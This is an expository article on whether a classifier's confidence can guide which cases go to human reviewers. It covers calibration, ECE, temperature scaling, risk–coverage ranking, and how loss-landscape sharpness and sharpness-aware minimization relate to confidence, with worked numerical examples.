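# Loss-landscape geometry as a guide to when a model's confidence can be trusted for oversight

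## Confidence, sharpness and what a deferral decision needs

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a medical scan, and returns an answer and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people commonly read as the probability that the answer is right. This number matters most when a person can take over the cases where the network is unsure. A hospital might let a network read the scans where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a radiologist. A company might send out a language model's confident answers and hold back the doubtful ones. Such arrangements work only if confidence helps identify which answers are wrong, and networks often assign high confidence to their mistakes.

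Some researchers look for help in the geometry of training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training examples. Moving the trained weights slightly may raise the loss steeply or slowly. Some researchers have found that training toward "flat" regions, where the loss rises slowly, gives more accurate confidence, while others have found well-calibrated networks at "sharp" points, where it rises steeply. Whether either finding could help decide which cases a person should see depends on what that decision requires of a confidence score.

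### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the model picks the first class with confidence 0.936. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others, so it is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. In this example, the confidence is 0.936 whichever class is correct, but the margin is 3 if the first class is correct and −3 if the second is.

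Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who found the image classifiers of their day badly overconfident, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{answer is right}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

If a network is calibrated, 80 of 100 answers at confidence 0.8 should be right. A network is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence is lower than its accuracy. Miscalibration has persisted since the networks of 2017. *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some newer architectures do better, but describes miscalibration as still widespread in applications such as object detection.

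A single answer is either right or wrong, so nobody can tell from it whether 0.8 was the correct confidence. Calibration shows only over a whole dataset, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

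$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 test questions as follows.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

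The last column adds up to a test ECE of 0.075. The model is overconfident in every bin, by 7.5 percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, uses only the worst bin and is 0.10. Both measures depend somewhat on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide differences in calibration within them, while narrow bins contain very few answers. Valdenegro-Toro offers only rules of thumb for choosing them, such as setting the number of bins to about the square root of the number of answers.

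Expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on which data go into the bins. A network that classifies every training example correctly, with confidence close to 1, has a training ECE close to zero. The same network makes mistakes on test data, and if its confidence stays close to 1 there, its test ECE is roughly its test error rate. An ECE figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labeled as training or test.

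### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for a miscalibrated network leaves the weights alone. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+\dots+e^{z_K/T}}$$

With $T=2$ the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.736. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach equality. As it shrinks toward zero, the top class takes everything. (Users of language models know the same operation as a setting for how random the text should be, which they usually adjust by hand.)

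To calibrate a classifier, an engineer runs it on labelled held-out data and chooses the $T$ that minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct class. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is an easy problem with a single best value, provided the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out data. If it makes none, the fit drives $T$ toward zero and the confidence toward 1, even though the network may have avoided mistakes only because the held-out set is small. One remedy the paper suggests is to forbid temperatures below 1.

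Cross-entropy is typically also the loss that trained the network. The usual explanation for why minimizing it again helps is that one number fitted to fresh data can hardly overfit, unlike millions of weights fitted to a training set. Mattei and Loureiro warn that the full story is probably more complicated. Guo and colleagues found that fitting a single temperature cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. No answer changed, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't affect which one is largest.

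This method is hard to beat by changing how the model is trained, because it takes a fraction of a second to fit and doesn't reduce accuracy. But it needs labelled data that resemble the cases the model will be used on, and such data may not be available.

### Why calibration is not enough

A model that assigns confidence 0.8 to every input and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing what to defer, because a reviewer looking for the doubtful cases can do no better than pick at random. Valdenegro-Toro lists this as a degenerate case, and ECE does not penalize it. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the average outcome does at least as well on ECE and the other established calibration measures as reporting the true probability for each case.

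The constant model lacks ranking quality, which is how well a score places wrong answers below right ones, whatever the score's absolute values. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model gets 0.5. A score that separates right from wrong perfectly gets 1, and halving every value would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC at 1. Some measures reflect both calibration and ranking quality, such as the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore warns against crediting calibration alone when a Brier score improves.

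Temperature scaling corrects calibration but barely changes how a model ranks cases by confidence. It cannot reorder them when there are only two classes, though it can slightly when there are more. For example, take one input with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 (and almost nothing elsewhere) and another with 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. At $T=2$ the top values become 0.55 and 0.50, so the second input drops below the first. In practice such swaps have very little effect. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, applied temperature scaling to three network designs on CIFAR-100. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell each time, but the networks became hardly any better at setting aside the inputs they got wrong. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reordered the cases and brought the largest improvement.

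### A thousand cases and two hundred reviews

Abstention is declining to answer, and deferral is passing the case to a person or another system. Both usually rely on a threshold, with the model answering only when its score is high enough. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Moving the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) observes that, for a given model, the quality of this curve depends on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness.

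An example shows how much depends on the ranking. A model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers have time for 200 cases and get 5% of them, or 10, wrong.

| Choice of the 200 cases | Model errors among them | Errors left in the other 800 | Selective risk | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| A good score | 70 | 30 | 3.75% | 10 | 40 |
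| At random | 20 | 80 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

Every row has 80% coverage and 200 reviews, so the difference between 40 and 90 errors comes only from the order in which the cases are ranked. The model alone would make 100 errors. Random deferral reduces that total by 10, while the good score reduces it by 60 with the same number of reviews.

This calculation depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. A clinic with a fixed number of review hours can sort the day's cases by score and send the lowest fifth to its doctors. If cases arrive one at a time, it can set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores on held-out data, which is the general procedure in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025). Squaring every score and recomputing the percentile would send the same 200 cases to review.

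The table's top row is the benchmark that Rabanser and Papernot use. A model with 90% accuracy could reach zero selective risk at any coverage up to 90% if its score ranked the cases perfectly. Real systems fall short partly because their scores rank cases poorly, but also because some inputs are ambiguous for any model, some models are too weak for the task, and a shift in the data can degrade a score that worked well before.

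The example also generously assumes that reviewers err on only 5% of the deferred cases, even though the score picks out cases that are hard for the model. If people find the same cases hard and err on 20% of them, they contribute 40 errors and the total under the good score rises to 70. At 35% the total returns to 100, so the reviews no longer reduce errors. Reviewers can sometimes get information that the model lacks. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) describes an inspection camera that cannot tell dust from an impurity because it views the part from a fixed angle. More labelled pictures would not help, but a person can pick the part up and examine it from another side.

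### When the threshold is a fixed number

Many systems have no quota of reviews and follow a rule such as "defer below 0.8". Calibration matters for such a rule because it uses the confidence value itself. The threshold can be derived from costs. Suppose a review costs 15% as much as an uncorrected error, and reviewers err 5% of the time. Deferring a case then costs 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 of an error on average, while letting the model answer costs $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that it is right. Deferral is cheaper exactly when $p$ is below 0.8, so the rule is sound only if the model's confidence is close to $p$.

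Suppose the same 1,000 cases now have two possible answers each, and a calibrated model's confidence is below 0.8 on only the 200 cases with 70 errors. Of these, 100 have confidence below two thirds and contain 45 errors, while the other 100 have confidence between two thirds and 0.8 and contain 25. Doubling all the logits changes neither the answers nor their order by confidence, but it raises a confidence of two thirds to 0.8. The rule then defers only the 100 least confident cases. 55 of the model's errors remain and the reviewers add 5, so the total rises from 40 to 60 while half of the review time goes unused.

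Halving the logits causes the opposite problem. Every case the calibrated model rated below 0.94 now falls below 0.8, so the queue may be far longer than the reviewers can handle. The right temperature would fix both problems, but no temperature would help if the score had ranked the errors randomly among the 1,000 cases.

### The loss landscape and its sharpness

Let $\theta$ be the list of all the network's weights and $L(\theta)$ the network's average loss on the training set. If there were only two weights, $L$ would be a surface over a plane, which is why it is called a "loss landscape". Real networks have too many dimensions to draw, so researchers plot slices. They pick a random direction $\delta$ and graph $L(\theta+\alpha\delta)$ against $\alpha$. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plotted such slices for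 language models with 93 and 170 million weights and found that the valleys widened early in training.

Near a minimum $\theta^*$ the slope of the loss is close to zero, and the second derivatives govern what happens when the weights move by a small amount $\delta$:

$$L(\theta^*+\delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the matching eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. A step of length $r$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$, so a step of 0.1 raises it by about 0.5 when $\lambda=100$ but only 0.005 when $\lambda=1$. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises under small steps like these, and flatness is the opposite.

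Two summaries of the Hessian are common. The largest eigenvalue describes the steepest direction. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, describes a typical one. If every weight receives independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the loss rises on average by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(H)$. For 170 million weights, the full matrix would have about 29 quadrillion entries, so in practice both summaries are estimated without writing it out. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses standard methods for this. It estimates the largest eigenvalue with an iterative procedure (Lanczos) and the trace with random probes (Hutchinson's method).

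The choice of sharpness measure can change a conclusion. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) describes a simple family of models where the flattest minima by a trace-based measure have a balanced structure that the flattest minima by largest eigenvalue need not share. Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness over a sizeable perturbation of the weights often explained differences in trained networks' gaps between test and training loss much better than curvature at the exact point. The ordinary Hessian also depends on how the network is parameterized, so two sets of weights with identical outputs can differ in sharpness.

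In statistics, "sharpness" also means how concentrated a predictive distribution is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) use it this way in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, and advise forecasters to seek as much sharpness as calibration allows. One of their imaginary forecasters issues the same long-run climate distribution every day. That forecaster is calibrated by the standard check, but the forecasts are too spread out to be informative, much like a constant confidence of 0.8. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the word in this sense. Sharpness in this sense describes a model's outputs and has no direct connection with the loss around its weights.

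### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned flatness into a training goal. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

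Finding that maximum exactly would be too expensive, so each iteration approximates it with two steps. SAM moves uphill from the current weights $\theta_t$ by a distance $\rho$ along the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction of steepest rise. It then computes the gradient at this higher point and uses it to update the original weights:

$$\tilde\theta_t=\theta_t+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta_t)$$

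Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the downhill step, and both gradients come from the same small batch of training examples. SAM does not compute a Hessian. The loss at the higher point is, to a first approximation, $L(\theta_t)+\rho\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|$, so SAM penalizes steep slopes as well as high loss.

Each SAM step needs two gradient computations, while an ordinary training step needs one. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let their ordinary runs make up to twice as many passes through the data. Even so, SAM cut the test error of one strong network from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This gain in accuracy does not show whether the network assigns any lower confidence to its remaining errors.

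### Three uses of geometry

Studies that connect geometry with confidence put it to three quite different uses, and success in one is weak evidence for the others.

Some researchers compute a single sharpness value for a whole network and compare it with the network's ECE. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracks both values while small image classifiers train. A dependable relation between them could help an engineer choose among saved versions of a network or identify one that needs recalibration. It could not help select cases for review, because the network's sharpness value is the same for all 1,000 cases. An engineer with labelled held-out data can also measure the ECE directly, without computing sharpness.

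Geometry can instead be used to change the model during training, as in SAM. Tan and colleagues trained the same type of large image classifier with SAM and with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The SAM network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy, whereas the ordinary network's confidence was well above its accuracy. A closer match makes a "defer below 0.8" rule safer. But a clinic that can review only 200 cases needs a better ranking of errors, which has to be measured separately.

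A training method's success also doesn't show that low sharpness caused it. Cheng and colleagues make this point about generalization. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, often improves test performance. Yet weight size doesn't reliably predict which trained networks will generalize best, because rescaling can change it greatly without changing a network's outputs. Similarly, SAM could consistently improve calibration even if measured sharpness predicted calibration poorly.

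Choosing the 200 cases requires a score that varies by input, and curvature can supply that as well. In a flat direction, many nearby settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature at the trained weights to generate a spread of such settings, and if they give different answers for an input, that is a reason to defer it. Here flatness is a reason to doubt particular answers, whereas in the other two uses it is a hopeful sign about the model. Softmax confidence already provides a score for each input without extra computation, so a curvature-based score is worth computing only if it places more of the model's 100 errors among the 200 reviewed cases than softmax confidence does.

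## What the mathematics says about curvature and confidence

A network's sharpness and its confidence are partly the same quantity, because the cross-entropy loss and its Hessian both depend on the network's predicted probabilities. Some of any measured link between flatness and confidence therefore follows from algebra alone. Other things equal, a more confident network is flatter, which weakens the case for expecting flat networks to be less overconfident.

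### How probabilities enter the Hessian

For a training example whose correct class is $c$, the loss in terms of the logits is

$$\ell=-\log p_c=-z_c+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The label appears in the loss only through the linear term $-z_c$, where $c$ is the correct class, so it drops out of the second derivatives. These form the matrix $\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, with $p_k(1-p_k)$ on the diagonal and $-p_kp_l$ elsewhere.

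To get from logits to weights, let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell=J^\top\bigl(\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top\bigr)J+\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2_\theta z_k .$$

The average of the first term over the $n$ training examples is the Gauss-Newton matrix:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_i^\top\bigl(\text{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\bigr)J_i .$$

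The second term contains the errors $p_k-y_k$, so it shrinks as the network fits its training examples, and $G$ then approximates the Hessian well. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, cite several studies that observed this approximation near trained minima.

With two classes, only the difference $z$ between the two logits matters, and the middle factor reduces to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and approaches zero as the model becomes certain. At $z=2.2$, $p=0.90$ and the factor is 0.090. Doubling $z$ to 4.4 gives $p=0.988$ and a factor of 0.012, so the predicted class is the same but the loss is about 7.5 times flatter at the output. The effect can be larger with more classes. Doubling the logits 4, 1 and 0 lowers the trace of the middle factor from 0.121 to 0.0056, a factor of about 22.

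The factor does not depend on the label, so it is 0.012 whether the confident answer is right or wrong. The slope, however, is −0.012 at a logit of 4.4 if the answer is right and 0.988 if it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore lies on a steep part of the loss where curvature is close to zero. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for a last-layer flatness measure and used it to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They found that these examples often lie in large flat regions where the model is confidently wrong.

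Training to a minimum doesn't remove the slopes of the loss on individual examples, since only their average has to be zero. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives an example with three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 2/3 to label 1, and there the three slopes cancel, though none of them is zero. For a small change to one of these inputs, a published bound that keeps only the curvature terms understates the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210. Opazo also tested five trained image networks by shifting the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For shifts of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term alone predicted in every case.

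The output effect also offers a simple explanation for a result in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (2021). Zhang, Reid and colleagues trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits until it made no training errors, at epoch 140 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and then continued for another 1,000 epochs. The network's classifications of the training and test images stopped changing, but the loss and sharpness kept falling.

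### What the Jacobian can change

The factor of 7.5 applies to curvature with respect to the logit. Curvature with respect to the weights also depends on $J$, by an amount that varies across weights.

In the last layer, a logit is the product of a weight vector and the features $h$ that the earlier layers supply. Its derivative with respect to those weights is just $h$. Doubling the last-layer weights doubles the logits without touching $h$, so the last layer's curvature falls by the full 7.5. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive the exact trace for this layer in a common type of image network:

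$$\text{tr}(H_{\text{last}})=\|h\|^2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

With ten classes, the sum starts near 0.9, because the untrained network spreads its probability evenly, and approaches zero as the predictions become certain. Taleghani and colleagues infer that the trace should generally decline during training, although a change in the features' length can interfere with this decline.

For weights in earlier layers, doubling the last layer also doubles the Jacobian. Since $J$ appears twice in $G$, this alone multiplies the curvature by four, but the middle factor shrinks as the logit grows. From a logit of 1.1 to 2.2, the middle factor roughly halves (from 0.187 to 0.090), so the curvature in earlier layers rises by a factor of 1.9. From 2.2 to 4.4, the middle factor shrinks more, and the curvature falls by a factor of only 1.9. The peak is at a confidence of about 0.92. A network's total sharpness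 combines this pattern with the last layer's, though very high confidence eventually flattens every layer.

The Jacobian $J$ also determines whether curvature can help select cases for review. In a two-class problem, sorting inputs by $p(1-p)$ reverses the order given by confidence. An input's curvature can therefore improve on softmax confidence only through $J$, which reflects how strongly the weights affect that answer.

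### Large weights and flat minima

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, used this algebra to argue against flatness as a sign of a good model. The argument starts from a toy network that multiplies three weights together, with an exponential loss that behaves much like cross-entropy once the loss is low. If all three weights equal $w$ and the loss is $e^{-w^3}$, the trace of the Hessian is

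$$\text{tr}(H)=3w^4e^{-w^3}.$$

Raising $w$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the polynomial part by 16 but divides the exponential part by about 1,100, so the trace falls from 1.10 to 0.016. Granziol expects the same in deep networks, where the Hessian is again roughly a polynomial in the weights times an exponential. This extension to deep networks is heuristic, but if it holds, solutions with low loss and large weights should look flat, and L2 regularization, a form of weight decay, should produce sharper ones even though it usually improves accuracy on new data.

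Granziol trained five kinds of network with and without L2 regularization. The table gives either the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Network and data | Held-out result, without → with L2 | Sharpness, without → with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | Accuracy 93.5% → 94.1% | Largest eigenvalue 12.3 → 15.8 |
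| One hidden layer, handwritten digits | Accuracy 94.4% → 96.7% | Frobenius norm 0.12 → 0.16 |
| Nine-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | Gap between test and training loss 1.89 → 1.57 | Frobenius norm 0.01 → 0.02 |
| 164-layer residual network, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy 73.1% → 77.4% | Frobenius norm 0.00005 → 0.003 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy more than 5 points higher | Frobenius norm 0.00000023 → 0.0001 |

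In every case the regularized network did better and was sharper. Logistic regression is the cleanest test because its loss has no separate valleys where training could end up, and only the penalty differs. The two residual networks showed the largest differences in sharpness, and both fitted nearly all of their training data with or without regularization. The wide network uses batch normalization, which rescales signals using the current batch's statistics during training and fixed averages afterward. When Granziol measured curvature with the fixed averages, the regularized network's largest eigenvalue was nearly 1,000 times that of the unregularized one.

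Granziol also compared two training algorithms on the same network. Gadam, an adaptive method that averages the weights over training, reached higher CIFAR-100 accuracy than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and its solution had a largest eigenvalue almost 40 times as high. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two runs also used different forms and amounts of weight decay.

The experiments measured accuracy and loss but not calibration. They still suggest how flatness and overconfidence could occur together. Without a penalty, the weights and logits can keep growing after the network has fitted its training data. Training confidence then approaches 1, the curvature approaches zero, and the network may keep much of that confidence when it is wrong on new data.

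### Changing sharpness without changing any output

Factors other than confidence also affect sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that one can change sharpness greatly without changing any of the network's outputs. The argument uses the rectifier (ReLU), a common function inside networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, and dividing the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ cancels the change.

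The smallest example has two weights:

$$z=w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x).$$

With $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2.2$, the input $x=1$ gives a logit of 2.2 and a confidence of 0.90. The derivatives of $z$ with respect to the two weights are 2.2 and 1, so the trace of the Hessian on this example is $0.090\times(2.2^2+1^2)=0.52$. Changing the weights to $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=22$ leaves the network's function the same for every $x$, so every answer, every confidence and the ECE on any dataset are unchanged. But the derivatives become 22 and 0.1, and the trace rises to about 43, a more than 80-fold increase in sharpness.

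Dinh and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU networks. For any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there is another with identical outputs whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as one likes. Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. If flatness is the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant, every minimum is infinitely flat. Re-expressing the weights through a smooth invertible function can also make the flatter of two minima the sharper one.

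The rescaling argument was made against the claim that flat minima generalize better, but it applies equally to calibration. No rule of the form "sharpness above this value means poor calibration" can hold for all settings of the weights. A correlation could still hold among networks trained in the ordinary way. Granziol objects that rescaling distorts gradients as much as Hessians, yet gradient descent works well in practice, where nobody rescales the weights during training.

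At epoch 639 of the run on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the layers with $\alpha=5.9$. The sharpness jumped, then fell quickly as training resumed, and the network soon returned to nearly the same classifications. They conclude that rescaling moves the weights into a region that training doesn't normally visit. Shoham and colleagues add that weight decay favors one of two networks with the same outputs, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. In the two-weight example, setting both weights to about 1.48 gives the smallest penalty for a logit of 2.2. This is also the flattest of the equivalent settings, with a trace of 0.40.

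So the rescaling argument is much weaker against comparisons between networks with the same design and training recipe than against comparisons across architectures, optimizers or amounts of weight decay, where the typical balance between layers may differ.

### Measures that survive rescaling

One response is to multiply the curvature by the size of the weights, so that the two effects of rescaling cancel. Three common measures do this.

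Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced, combines the blocks $H_{ij}$ of the last layer's Hessian with the inner products of the class weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$. Opazo gives its exact value for one example, with $W$ the matrix of all the class weight vectors:

$$\kappa=\sum_{i,j}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle\,\text{tr}(H_{ij})=\|h\|^2\,\text{tr}\bigl(W^\top(\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W\bigr).$$

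(Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum.) Adaptive sharpness, the version that Cheng and colleagues use, multiplies each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the matching weight:

$$H_{\text{adaptive}}=\text{diag}(|\theta|)\,H\,\text{diag}(|\theta|).$$

The Fisher–Rao norm, in the version that uses the model's own probabilities, is $\theta^\top G\,\theta$.

In the two-weight network, relative flatness is $z^2p(1-p)$, the trace of the adaptive Hessian is twice that, and the Fisher–Rao norm is four times that. These measures depend on the weights only through the logit, so each has the same value at $(1, 2.2)$ and $(0.1, 22)$, but all three still contain the factor $p(1-p)$.

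| Logit $z$ | Confidence | $p(1-p)$ | $z^2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.435 |
| 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.232 |
| 8.8 | 0.9998 | 0.00015 | 0.012 |

Confidence thus affects the corrected measures too. Ordinary last-layer curvature falls steadily as confidence rises, but the corrected measures rise and then fall, so a value of about 0.23 fits both a hesitant network and a very confident one. The same holds in larger networks, because multiplying the whole last layer by $c$ multiplies each weight's influence on the logits, relative to its size, by $c$. A two-class example's contribution then changes in proportion to $c^2p(1-p)$.

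The corrections also differ in which rescalings leave them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out that measures designed to stay the same when whole layers are rescaled can still change when individual neurons are rescaled by different amounts. Suppose two features have values (1, 1) and weights (1, 1), so the logit is 2. Doubling the first feature and halving its weight keeps the logit at 2, but the product of squared lengths in relative flatness rises from 4 to 6.25. Taleghani and colleagues describe their version for image networks as invariant to such changes, but it contains the same product. Adaptive sharpness doesn't change under these rescalings because it treats each weight separately.

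Researchers often replace relative flatness with a simpler upper bound, $\|W\|^2\|h\|^2(1-\|p\|^2)$, which brings back the problem that relative flatness was meant to solve. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, so the softmax output stays the same, but it can make the bound arbitrarily large. Opazo shows that the standard convention of setting one reference class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with centering the weights around their mean. Centering fixes this problem, but the factor $1-\|p\|^2$, which equals $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, remains.

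If sharpness means little without the size of the logits, measuring both should help. Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that it does, though for generalization and not calibration. They took pairs of trained networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss. When they measured sharpness by the trace of the adaptive Hessian and complexity by the size of the weights, this happened in 49.5% of pairs for one residual network without batch normalization. Using the size of the logits instead of the weights reduced that to 4.1%. The same combination was less reliable for a wide residual network without batch normalization, where it got 27.7% of pairs wrong.

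### Soft rank and the assumption of calibration

*Flatness After All?* makes the most direct theoretical connection between curvature and calibration. It proposes to measure flatness by the soft rank of the Hessian:

$$\text{rank}_\gamma(H)=\text{tr}\bigl(H(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\bigr)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues and $\gamma$ is the weight decay coefficient. Each direction in weight space counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is well above $\gamma$ and nearly 0 if it is well below. With $\gamma=0.1$, eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.01 give a soft rank of 1.99. Raising the largest to 100 multiplies the trace by nine but moves the soft rank only to 2.00. It is therefore less a measure of how steep the valley is than of how many directions the training data pin down.

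Shoham and colleagues relate this number to the generalization gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. A classical result states that for large $n$

$$n\cdot\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\approx\text{tr}\bigl(C\,(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\bigr).$$

Here $C$ is the average, over examples, of the loss gradient times its own transpose. It measures how hard individual examples pull on the weights, while the inverse Hessian describes how far the weights move in response (the same inverse curvature that uncertainty methods treat as a variance). In a classifier, $C$ has almost the same form as the Gauss-Newton matrix:

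$$C=\mathbb E\bigl[J^\top(y-p)(y-p)^\top J\bigr],\qquad G=\mathbb E\bigl[J^\top(\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J\bigr].$$

The middle factor of $C$ contains the model's actual squared errors, while that of $G$ contains the squared errors expected if the model's probabilities were correct. For two-class cases with $p=0.9$, if 90% of the answers are right, the average squared error is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$, which equals $p(1-p)$. If only 70% are right, it is 0.25, about 2.8 times as large.

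For a calibrated model, $C$ equals $G$, provided the errors and the uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of the outputs. The Hessian also equals $G$, and the formula reduces to the soft rank, up to a term that shrinks with $\gamma$. For example, a calibrated model with a soft rank of 2,000, trained on 10,000 examples, should have a loss about 0.2 higher on new data than on its training data.

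Without calibration, a second factor enters:

$$n\cdot\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\approx\frac{\text{tr}(C)}{\text{tr}(G)}\cdot\text{rank}_\gamma(G).$$

This approximation relies on the empirical observation that $C$ and $G$ are roughly proportional. The ratio is essentially the model's mean squared error divided by its mean uncertainty. It is 1 for a calibrated model and above 1 for an overconfident one, although overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

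This ratio cannot be estimated from training data once the model overfits. Shoham and colleagues prove that if a network assigns a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ to the correct class of every training example, with $\epsilon$ below one half, the ratio on those data is at most $2\epsilon$. Consider a two-class network that is always 0.99 confident and classifies all its training examples correctly but only 90% of new cases. The ratio is 0.01 on the training data and 9.9 on the new cases. The training estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 1,000, and it makes an overconfident network look extremely underconfident.

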